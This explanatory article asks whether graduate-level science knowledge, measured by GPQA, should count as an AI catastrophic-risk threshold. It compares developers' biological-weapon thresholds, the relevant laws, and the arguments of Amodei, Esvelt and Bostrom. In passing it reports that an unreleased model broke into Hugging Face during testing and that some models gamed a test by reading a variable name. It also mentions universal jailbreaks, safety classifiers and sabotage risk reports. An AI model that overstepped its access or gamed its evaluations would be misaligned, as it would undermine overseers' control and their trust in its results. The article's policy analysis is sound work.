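# Should graduate-level scientific knowledge count as an existential-risk threshold for AI?

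## What counts as graduate-level knowledge and as a risk threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer or a law requires stronger safeguards around a model. Most of the debate about where to set these thresholds concerns biological and chemical weapons, because a model that can help a chemistry student can also help someone who wants to use chemistry to do harm. One possible threshold is graduate-level scientific knowledge, which is what a person learns in advanced university study of a science and could find in textbooks and published papers.

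Current models have that knowledge by any ordinary examination standard. So do a great many people, and almost none of them has caused a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' commentary *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts the number of virologists from top programmes at a few hundred and notes that they have not felt inclined to start a pandemic. One explanation for this record, which the commentary favours, is that people with the knowledge could do great harm but do not want to. If so, a model that offers the same knowledge to hundreds of millions of users, a few of whom do want to, increases the risk a great deal. Another possible explanation is that the knowledge was never enough, and most of the experts would have failed had they tried. If so, a model that passes the examination changes the risk much less. The record alone cannot settle which explanation is right, because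 so few experts have tried.

### How GPQA measures it

The usual measure of graduate-level knowledge is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and seven co-authors released in November 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the design. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. To check that the questions were "Google-proof", the designers gave them to skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and used it for more than 30 minutes on average. They got 34% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%. That 31-point gap is the best reason to call what GPQA measures graduate-level knowledge, because half an hour of searching did not make up for years of study.

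Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question entered Diamond only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered wrongly. Those experts therefore have a perfect score on Diamond. The 65% and 34% figures are for the full set, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from a company that tests models independently, shows them beside Diamond. A fair comparison requires experts who did not check the questions. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, recruited some in 2024, and they scored just under 70%, according to a press report in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates from experts' self-reported times that a Diamond question takes a person between 5 and 190 minutes.

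Models soon passed these baselines. *FrontierScience* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, gives 39% for GPT-4 when the benchmark came out and 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later. OpenAI's o1 scored 78% in September 2024 and was the first model to beat the recruited PhDs. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.0% for the model of that name, or about 190 of the 198 questions. That is the model's best result at any effort setting, which controls how long it reasons before answering, but Artificial Analysis's own runs support the figure, with scores of 96.1% and 96.3%. In November 2026 OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on its *GPQA Diamond* page with 96.5%, one question more than 96.0%.

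### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

When o1 beat the experts, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cautioned that this did not mean the model was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes, however, that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself, so that a good score on mathematics problems is described as "mathematical reasoning".

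The test's obvious weakness is its format, which supplies a well-posed question and lists the correct answer among four options. A model can also do well overall but unevenly across subjects. On a single attempt, o1 answered 92.8% of the physics questions correctly, but 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, the two subjects that matter most for the weapons debate. An overall score of 96% leaves little room for such a gap. The format also can't explain the whole result, because models have done well on open-ended questions too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. Models appear to have the knowledge, but it is uncertain how much other ability comes with it.

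Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), meaning that the leading models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. The essay lists three features that such tests share: they use only text, a human expert can finish a task within hours, and the answer is easy to grade. Much of science has none of these features. As a small illustration, Epoch's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. In Epoch's rough trials, people could do the task in well under half an hour.

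In its results for GPT-6 Astra and competing models, OpenAI lists Terminal-Bench Science next to GPQA Diamond. Terminal-Bench Science is a set of 70 research workflows that a model has to complete by typing commands into a computer.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 30.0% |
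| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 21.4% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 have the same GPQA score, but one completes far more of the research workflows than the other. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the GPQA score changed by about three questions while the workflow score nearly tripled, a difference that a GPQA threshold would have missed. Even the workflows cover only work done on a computer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that benchmark performance does not establish an ability to carry out an experiment from start to finish.

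### From a correct answer to a result in the world

Most of the disagreement is about what lies between knowing how to do something and doing it. The debate has its own terms for this, and examples from baking can illustrate most of them.

*Explicit knowledge* is what a person can write down, such as a recipe with its quantities and temperatures, or the chemistry of why bread rises. Graduate-level knowledge is mostly of this kind. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain by practice and example and find hard to put into words. An experienced baker can feel when dough has had enough kneading, and someone who has read every book on bread will still spoil the first few loaves. The boundary between the two can shift, because a patient teacher can sometimes put into words what had seemed to be pure feel. (The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about things that go wrong at the laboratory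 bench, tries to examine models on this middle ground.)

*Execution capacity* is broader and includes the skill, materials, equipment, organisation and time a person needs to carry out a plan. A surgeon who has done an operation a thousand times has the tacit knowledge it requires, but still cannot operate without a theatre, instruments and an anaesthetist.

*Agency* is a system's ability to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. Explaining how to ice a cake doesn't demonstrate agency. A model demonstrates some agency if it is told to "get a wedding cake here by Saturday", picks a bakery, discovers that the bakery has closed and finds another. *Physical actuation* means the ways in which decisions change the physical world, through human hands, robots or automated laboratories. A bread machine has actuation but almost no agency. The cake-ordering model has some agency but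 relies on a baker for the physical work.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does with an AI model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone. Suppose that beginners produce a decent loaf three times in ten with a cookbook and five times in ten with a model. The uplift is then 20 percentage points. It would probably be larger if the baseline were beginners with no help, and it might vanish if the baseline were beginners who could phone a baker. Uplift also depends on the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. An uplift figure therefore applies only to a particular model, group of users and baseline.

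### Three meanings of "should count"

A capability threshold is an if-then rule. If a model can do a certain thing, its developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have this form, as do the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nobody can directly observe whether a model could help with a weapon, so a test has to serve as a proxy, and the rule is only as reliable as the link between the test result and the model's actual ability.

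To say that graduate-level knowledge should count as a threshold can mean that the knowledge is *sufficient* for the risk when everything else is already in place. Knowledge alone is not sufficient, since anyone planning a large harm also needs the intention and the materials. The claim therefore assumes that some people have the motive, the money and access to a laboratory, and lack only the expertise. Whether such people exist, and how many, is an empirical question. The harmless record of science graduates is weaker evidence against their existence than it looks because, as noted at the start, almost none of those graduates ever tried to cause such harm.

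It can also mean that the knowledge is *necessary*, so that nobody could cause the catastrophe without it. Evaluators could then clear a model that scores at school level, though a high score would not show that a model is dangerous. But clearing the low-scoring model could still be a mistake, because a user planning an attack may already have the knowledge and want help with something else. Some systems that worry biosecurity researchers also can't answer exam questions at all. Chan and colleagues discuss biological foundation models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of prose and generate new sequences. A low score on GPQA would not show that such a model is safe.

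The most modest claim is that graduate-level knowledge is an early warning that a model needs closer tests. The knowledge doesn't have to be sufficient or necessary for a dangerous ability, but it does have to appear early enough before that ability to leave time to act, and it has to be absent from most models that pose no problem. Developers need the time to build safeguards. AI Frontiers points out that they have to define what a model should refuse, assemble training data, and build and test filters, which can take months. GPQA may have been a decent gauge in 2024, when the best scores were doubling within a year. Every leading model now scores above 90% and so triggers the warning, and evaluators learn almost nothing when the next model does too.

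These claims require different evidence, but people in the debate conflate them. For instance, an experiment in which novices with a chatbot fail at laboratory work is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim but has little bearing on the early-warning claim.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, but there is no agreement on how large. Definitions range from more than 50 deaths, in one law, to the collapse of global systems. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophe can be very large and still fall far short of extinction. For example, a pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would kill about 80 million people, far more than any legal definition requires, but about eight billion would survive.

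The abilities that matter probably differ as well. For an attack that kills 50 or 500 people, the worry is that a model might help a small group make a weapon that already exists. Extinction would presumably take something much harder to make and spread, perhaps something no human expert knows how to produce. Chan and colleagues treat each step from predicting a protein's function to building a hazardous organism as a separate technical achievement, and they report that no published study has yet experimentally confirmed a new human pathogen designed by AI. A threshold at graduate-level knowledge could therefore be about right for the smaller catastrophe but far too low for the existential one. However, a threshold at extinction-level ability would let through models that could help someone kill thousands.

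Someone who gives great weight to future generations will want to act on a much smaller probability of extinction than of a local disaster. They may therefore set a lower threshold for existential risk and want safeguards while the dangerous ability is still only a possibility. Two people could agree on everything a model can do and still set different thresholds.

### Four views of where the line belongs

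One view holds that widely taught expertise is enough to count as a threshold, because a model can give it to so many people that even a tiny share with bad intentions would be a serious danger. Others reply that a lack of practical skill, materials and organisation stops most would-be attackers, and that a model's answers supply little of these. A third group thinks a model becomes a grave threat once it can pursue long plans by itself and has hands, robots or automated laboratories to act through. The narrowest view counts only scarce expertise held by a few specialists, because a determined person could already learn the rest from a university library.

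## The thresholds in safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These thresholds are based on how much a model would help someone who wants such a weapon to get one. A score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, may be evidence of this, but none of the three frameworks sets its thresholds by that score or by graduate-level knowledge.

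### Who gets help, and with what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two such thresholds. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them.

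CB-2 concerns novel weapons and assumes a much better prepared user. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. A model meets CB-2 if such a team could use it to carry a project from design through to deployment, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote suggests that "small" means hundreds.

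OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar division between High and Critical capability. A model reaches High if it gives novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The second Critical condition therefore depends on the model's ability to act on its own and operate physical equipment.

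The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches this level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small rise in the chance of a very large attack could be enough to reach the level.

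| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Baseline | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a known kind of weapon and deploy it | None stated | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | Develop and deploy a novel weapon without a leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
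| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | The tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a novel threat, or leave the work to the model | None stated | As for High |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause more harm in the reference scenarios | None stated | "Severe" |

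Graduate-level knowledge has a different value to each of these users. The person in CB-1 and High lacks it, so a model that has it gives them something new. Under both thresholds, it takes evidence to determine whether that is enough to get them to a working weapon. The team in CB-2 already has several people with doctorates. A model with the same knowledge might save them time, but it wouldn't replace the specialist they are missing.

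If a developer compared each new model only with the best models already on sale, small improvements could add up to enough help for a novice to build a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's 2021 or Anthropic's 2023, prevents this, but a model can then cross the threshold even if rival models already offer the same help. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose the risk, its policy requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report.

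### How the wording of CB-2 changed

Anthropic introduced its first threshold above the undergraduate level in March 2025. It covers models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons, according to the list of policy revisions on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, removed the mention of states. Its threshold was whether a model could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

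The problem with the threshold was the phrase "significantly help", which covers anything that saves a team of experts months of reading, coding or data analysis. By 2026 most good models did that for most scientists. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already met the threshold if its wording was taken literally. Like GPQA, the threshold no longer distinguished one model from another.

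Anthropic changed the threshold in version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, and kept the new text in version 3.4. It said the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold, which used to depend on whether a model could provide assistance, now depends on whether it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

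This made the threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. A model now has to substitute for a leading specialist over the whole project, not just speed up the team. But the weapon no longer has to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19, as comparable damage is now enough.

The new wording also contains the factual claim that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. (A later section covers the reasons for believing this.) If the main barrier is something else, such as materials or organisation, a model could match the specialist's knowledge and the team would still fail. The policy partly accounts for this by requiring that the team could complete the work end to end. To apply this requirement properly, an evaluator has to judge much more than the model's knowledge.

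### From the wording to a test

Testing these thresholds directly would mean letting people try to make a weapon, so developers use substitute tasks and treat a certain score on each as a sign of the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls these scores "indicative thresholds" and shows how they work for both of its levels.

One of the tests for High is TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, altering any that came from a publication. They introduced realistic mistakes, described the failed result, and wrote three questions on each procedure about what had gone wrong. These questions are meant to test tacit knowledge that a model could not have found online. OpenAI gave the 156 questions to 12 other PhD scientists and set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%.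 GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after adjusting for questions it refused to answer.

OpenAI defines High by what a novice could do with the model's help, but part of its evidence is a written test on which the model has to match a good PhD scientist, so something close to graduate-level knowledge is again part of the assessment. The test is harder to prepare for than GPQA and closer to laboratory work, but it still measures what the model can answer, and no novice takes part. The score the model has to match is also a little unreliable, because it is the 80th percentile of 12 people and depends on how two or three of them happened to do.

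For the Critical threshold, OpenAI moved from questions with known answers to four tasks in which a model has to predict the results of real experiments. Three of the tasks are new and use unpublished data.

| Task | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which variants of a gene-delivery virus will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predict how mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
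| Predict how well viruses enter different animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predict mutations as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Each task has its own scale, so scores cannot be compared across rows. Some of the results come from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which OpenAI trains without the usual refusals so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. Astra fell short on all four tasks. On the first, it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529, even though the Terminal-Bench Science score nearly tripled between the two models. This suggests that the Critical tasks measure something beyond exam knowledge and general skill with research software, as a test of scarce expertise should.

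It's less clear that the thresholds are set at the right level. OpenAI writes that setting one for the three new tasks "is difficult". It chose the numbers through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. It has also just retired two earlier tests. In one, some interim versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software variable that each question had exactly one right answer.

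### Starting safeguards before the answer is known

Tests like these are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than at showing that it has crossed one. A model that answers laboratory questions better than most PhDs might be able to guide a novice, or the novice might still fail for reasons the test didn't measure. A developer with a high-scoring model therefore has to decide what to do without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold. Precautionary activation means switching on the safeguards at that stage because the developer can't rule out that it has.

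Anthropic did this first, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was then in force. Its lower threshold also concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, but covered radiological and nuclear weapons too. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models, partly because the model's knowledge of the subject had kept improving. It therefore applied the corresponding safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 protections, and described the step as provisional.

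OpenAI followed within two months. In June 2025 it warned that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was worried about novices reproducing known agents, not yet about entirely new weapons. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High, and in August it did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In both cases it stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical levels.

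When a press report says that a model "reached" a biological threshold in 2025, it usually means that the developer could no longer show that the model was below it. (A later section covers the uplift trials behind some of these decisions.) A precautionary declaration can turn out to be right. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and by the model's release in September it had concluded that Astra met that threshold.

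Precaution also lowers the threshold in practice. The written threshold is that a model can help a novice make a weapon, but developers act once they can no longer show that it can't. Poor scores on knowledge tests are some of the earliest evidence of safety that a developer loses as models improve. Once a model passes these tests, the developer can no longer argue that it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and needs another reason to think it safe. Graduate-level knowledge therefore influences when safeguards start, even though no framework mentions it. It serves roughly as an early warning, which is much weaker than a finding that the knowledge is sufficient for a catastrophe.

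There is a limit to how often a developer can use this reasoning, because its decisions depend more on judgement with each threshold it cannot rule out. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

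### Which safeguards follow

Most of the ASL-3 protections are meant to keep users from getting dangerous answers. The main ones are classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block material about weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, tracks new attacks, and exempts trusted users whose legitimate work the classifiers would otherwise block. Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without any classifiers.

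The balance between the two groups follows from the kind of user the threshold describes. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 security has to stop. It explained that the danger at the lower threshold came from many users getting unguarded access, and that this was likelier to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft. The concern with CB-1 is therefore the number of people a model might help.

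CB-2 calls for protection against a few capable adversaries. Anthropic plans to meet it by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identifying the most worrying pathways, and giving policymakers recommendations on early detection and response. For the whole industry, it recommends stronger protections that would make even well-staffed attackers unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. This would probably require security at about level 4 of the five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

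According to OpenAI's April 2025 update to its framework, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because OpenAI believes such a model could do harm before any customer has used it.

Anthropic once committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 2.2 of the policy still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

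Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not unconditionally commit to the second. It argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic still promises delays when it has a clear lead or when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, but only for "highly capable" models, which it defines by the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only CB-2 would trigger neither promise, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too.

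### How the law defines the harm

Companies wrote safety frameworks first, and laws then built on them. According to GovAI, these laws include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and it found that most of the policies include capability thresholds.

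SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds, but it leaves the choice of thresholds to them. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, one of which is a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

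That phrase comes closer than anything else in these texts to making expertise itself the criterion. However, the same definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. A model that only repeated graduate-level knowledge from textbooks and papers would therefore seem to fall outside the California definition. The definition is harder to apply to a model that adapts public facts to one user's particular problem. Whether a library contains that help "in substantially similar form" is debatable, and much of the debate over widely taught expertise depends on the answer.

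New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the law brought it closer to California's. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has no death count. It asks developers to consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could have, and to define their own risk tiers based on what models can do. Of the legal texts, it leaves the most room for a threshold based on widely taught knowledge, because teaching someone the basics is one way to lower those barriers.

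Anthropic's policy uses its own definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

The thresholds start at very different scales of harm. SB 53 starts at 51 people killed or injured, and OpenAI's framework at thousands. CB-2 starts at the scale of COVID-19, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths and probably several million more. None of the chemical and biological thresholds is therefore an existential-risk threshold in the strict sense, though someone worried about extinction might adopt them as an early safeguard.

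### Vague thresholds, assessed by the companies that set them

OpenAI's High level does not specify how many novices a model has to enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the wording could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 1,000 people with basic training tried to make a weapon, the first reading implies a one-in-ten chance that anyone would succeed because of the model, and the second implies that all 1,000 would. CB-1 has the same gap because it still contains the phrase "significantly help", which caused the trouble in CB-2.

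The same commentary expresses doubt that this matters much, though. It describes biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company offers a model only through its own servers, since small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for most crimes, but it is weaker for biology than for hacking, because a first attack with a contagious agent might not stay small, and withdrawing the model would not stop the outbreak. It also doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

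Other critics object to what the frameworks leave out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI downgraded or excluded key risk areas. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks, for example, in a group for which it is still developing threat models and tests. He notes that other laboratories do some of the same things but does not accept that as an excuse.

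The companies have conceded much of the charge that their thresholds are vague. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its pre-set capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It says in the policy that it cannot at present give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic argues that precision also has drawbacks. It dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024 because such tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and it later gave up fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. This is reasonable given how quickly tests become useless, but someone must judge whether the argument is strong, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that one party's idea of good risk assessment may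 be very different from another's.

At present, the companies mostly make these judgments themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. The policy requires outside review when a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and contains significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself require outside review. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

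Neither company claims this is ideal. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI let SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, test Astra before release, including a version with the biological safeguards removed. An outside tester can check a score, but OpenAI still decides which score counts as Critical.

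OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. None of the nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page between 7 October and 9 November was a new framework. A post of 18 November described a process built on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, with a review before each stage from research to public release.

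At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits for all AI developers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. OpenAI favours basing the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations.

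A perplexity threshold would be more like a GPQA threshold than like CB-1 or High. It would measure general ability without specifying an attacker, weapon or baseline, so it would apply even to a model that was dangerous for reasons nobody had thought of. Like GPQA, it would be a weak guide to any particular danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published values come from internal code that outsiders cannot check.

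## The view that widely taught expertise is enough

Killing on a very large scale takes both motive and ability, and very few people have ever had both. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, based much of his warning about biological weapons in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) on this observation. He worries that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive. CB-1 and High, the thresholds for helping people with basic technical training, reflect the same worry.

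The argument has five premises:

1. Very few people today have both the ability and the wish to kill on a very large scale.
2. One reason is that the ability takes years of training, and few people who want to commit mass murder complete it.
3. A model with the same expertise lets people skip the training.
4. A model has so many users that some of them will want to do this.
5. A single success could kill an enormous number of people.

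None of these premises requires the model to know anything universities don't teach. If they are all true, expertise that is harmless when limited to the people who now have it becomes dangerous once anyone can use it.

### Motive and ability

Amodei builds on the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning in 2000 that new technologies would bring mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. Amodei adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. A powerful AI model would give the loner the expert's skills, but he would still lack the expert's reasons not to use them.

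Evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated seems to contradict this. Amodei attributes the pattern to a selection effect. If an attack is difficult, the people who succeed will be capable, even if most people with the motive are not. He predicts that less able people would start to attempt such attacks if they became easy, as they already do with school shootings.

The argument can hold without the negative correlation, because a model could have far more users than there are trained specialists. Suppose that one person in ten million would commit mass murder with a biological weapon if they could, whatever their education. Among 30,000 trained specialists, the expected number of such people is 0.003. Among 500 million users of a model, it is 50. If each of the 50 had a 1% chance of success with the model's help, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%. These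 figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumed chance of success. If that were 0.01% for each person, the chance that at least one would succeed falls to about 0.5%.

AI Frontiers uses similar reasoning to conclude that models increase the probability of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. That follows only if access to a model is nearly as good as having a virologist's skills. If the model gives its users only some of those skills, the number of capable people grows by much less than the number of users.

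### Esvelt's 30,000 specialists

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a version of this argument before chatbots were widely available. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to follow the simplest published methods for assembling a virus. He started with the about 2,500 virology doctorates awarded in the United States in 20 years, added at least three times as many scientists from neighbouring fields who also work with viruses, and tripled the total because the United States trains about a third of such scientists.

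He expected the number to grow. By his account, other laboratories typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance within a year, undergraduates can do so after five years, and high-school students can after 12 or 13. A model that coached beginners could shorten these intervals. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), which Esvelt co-wrote, warns that chatbots without safeguards could dramatically increase the number of people able to kill tens of millions.

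Esvelt also tried to estimate how many people might want to start a pandemic. He separates extremists, who would use the threat of a pandemic to coerce others, from "zealots", who would want to release one. He estimates that more than 1,000 zealots are interested in such weapons. He thinks most of them could not do original research, but a few might have the skills to follow instructions or might try to learn those skills.

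According to Esvelt, these people could not yet cause a new pandemic in 2022 because nobody had credibly identified a virus that would start one. Once somebody did and published the details, ordinary doctoral skills would be enough. On this view, widely taught expertise is dangerous in combination with a particular discovery, and Esvelt proposed a "pandemic test-ban treaty" to delay that discovery. A threshold based on his reasoning would therefore have to account for what scientists have published as well as what a model can teach. He did not think the worst outcome was especially likely, but he compared it to a large nuclear war, where even a tiny chance is too much.

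### "Easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world in which knowledge would be enough. He starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb later turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

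In this alternative history, Szilard realises that he must keep the idea secret. But he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, and each explanation spreads the secret further. Before long, any inventive science student could work it out. The government might ban nuclear physics, but some of the physicists it dismissed would guess why. It might try to confiscate glass, metal and batteries, but these materials are everywhere. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, constant surveillance and executions for possessing the wrong materials.

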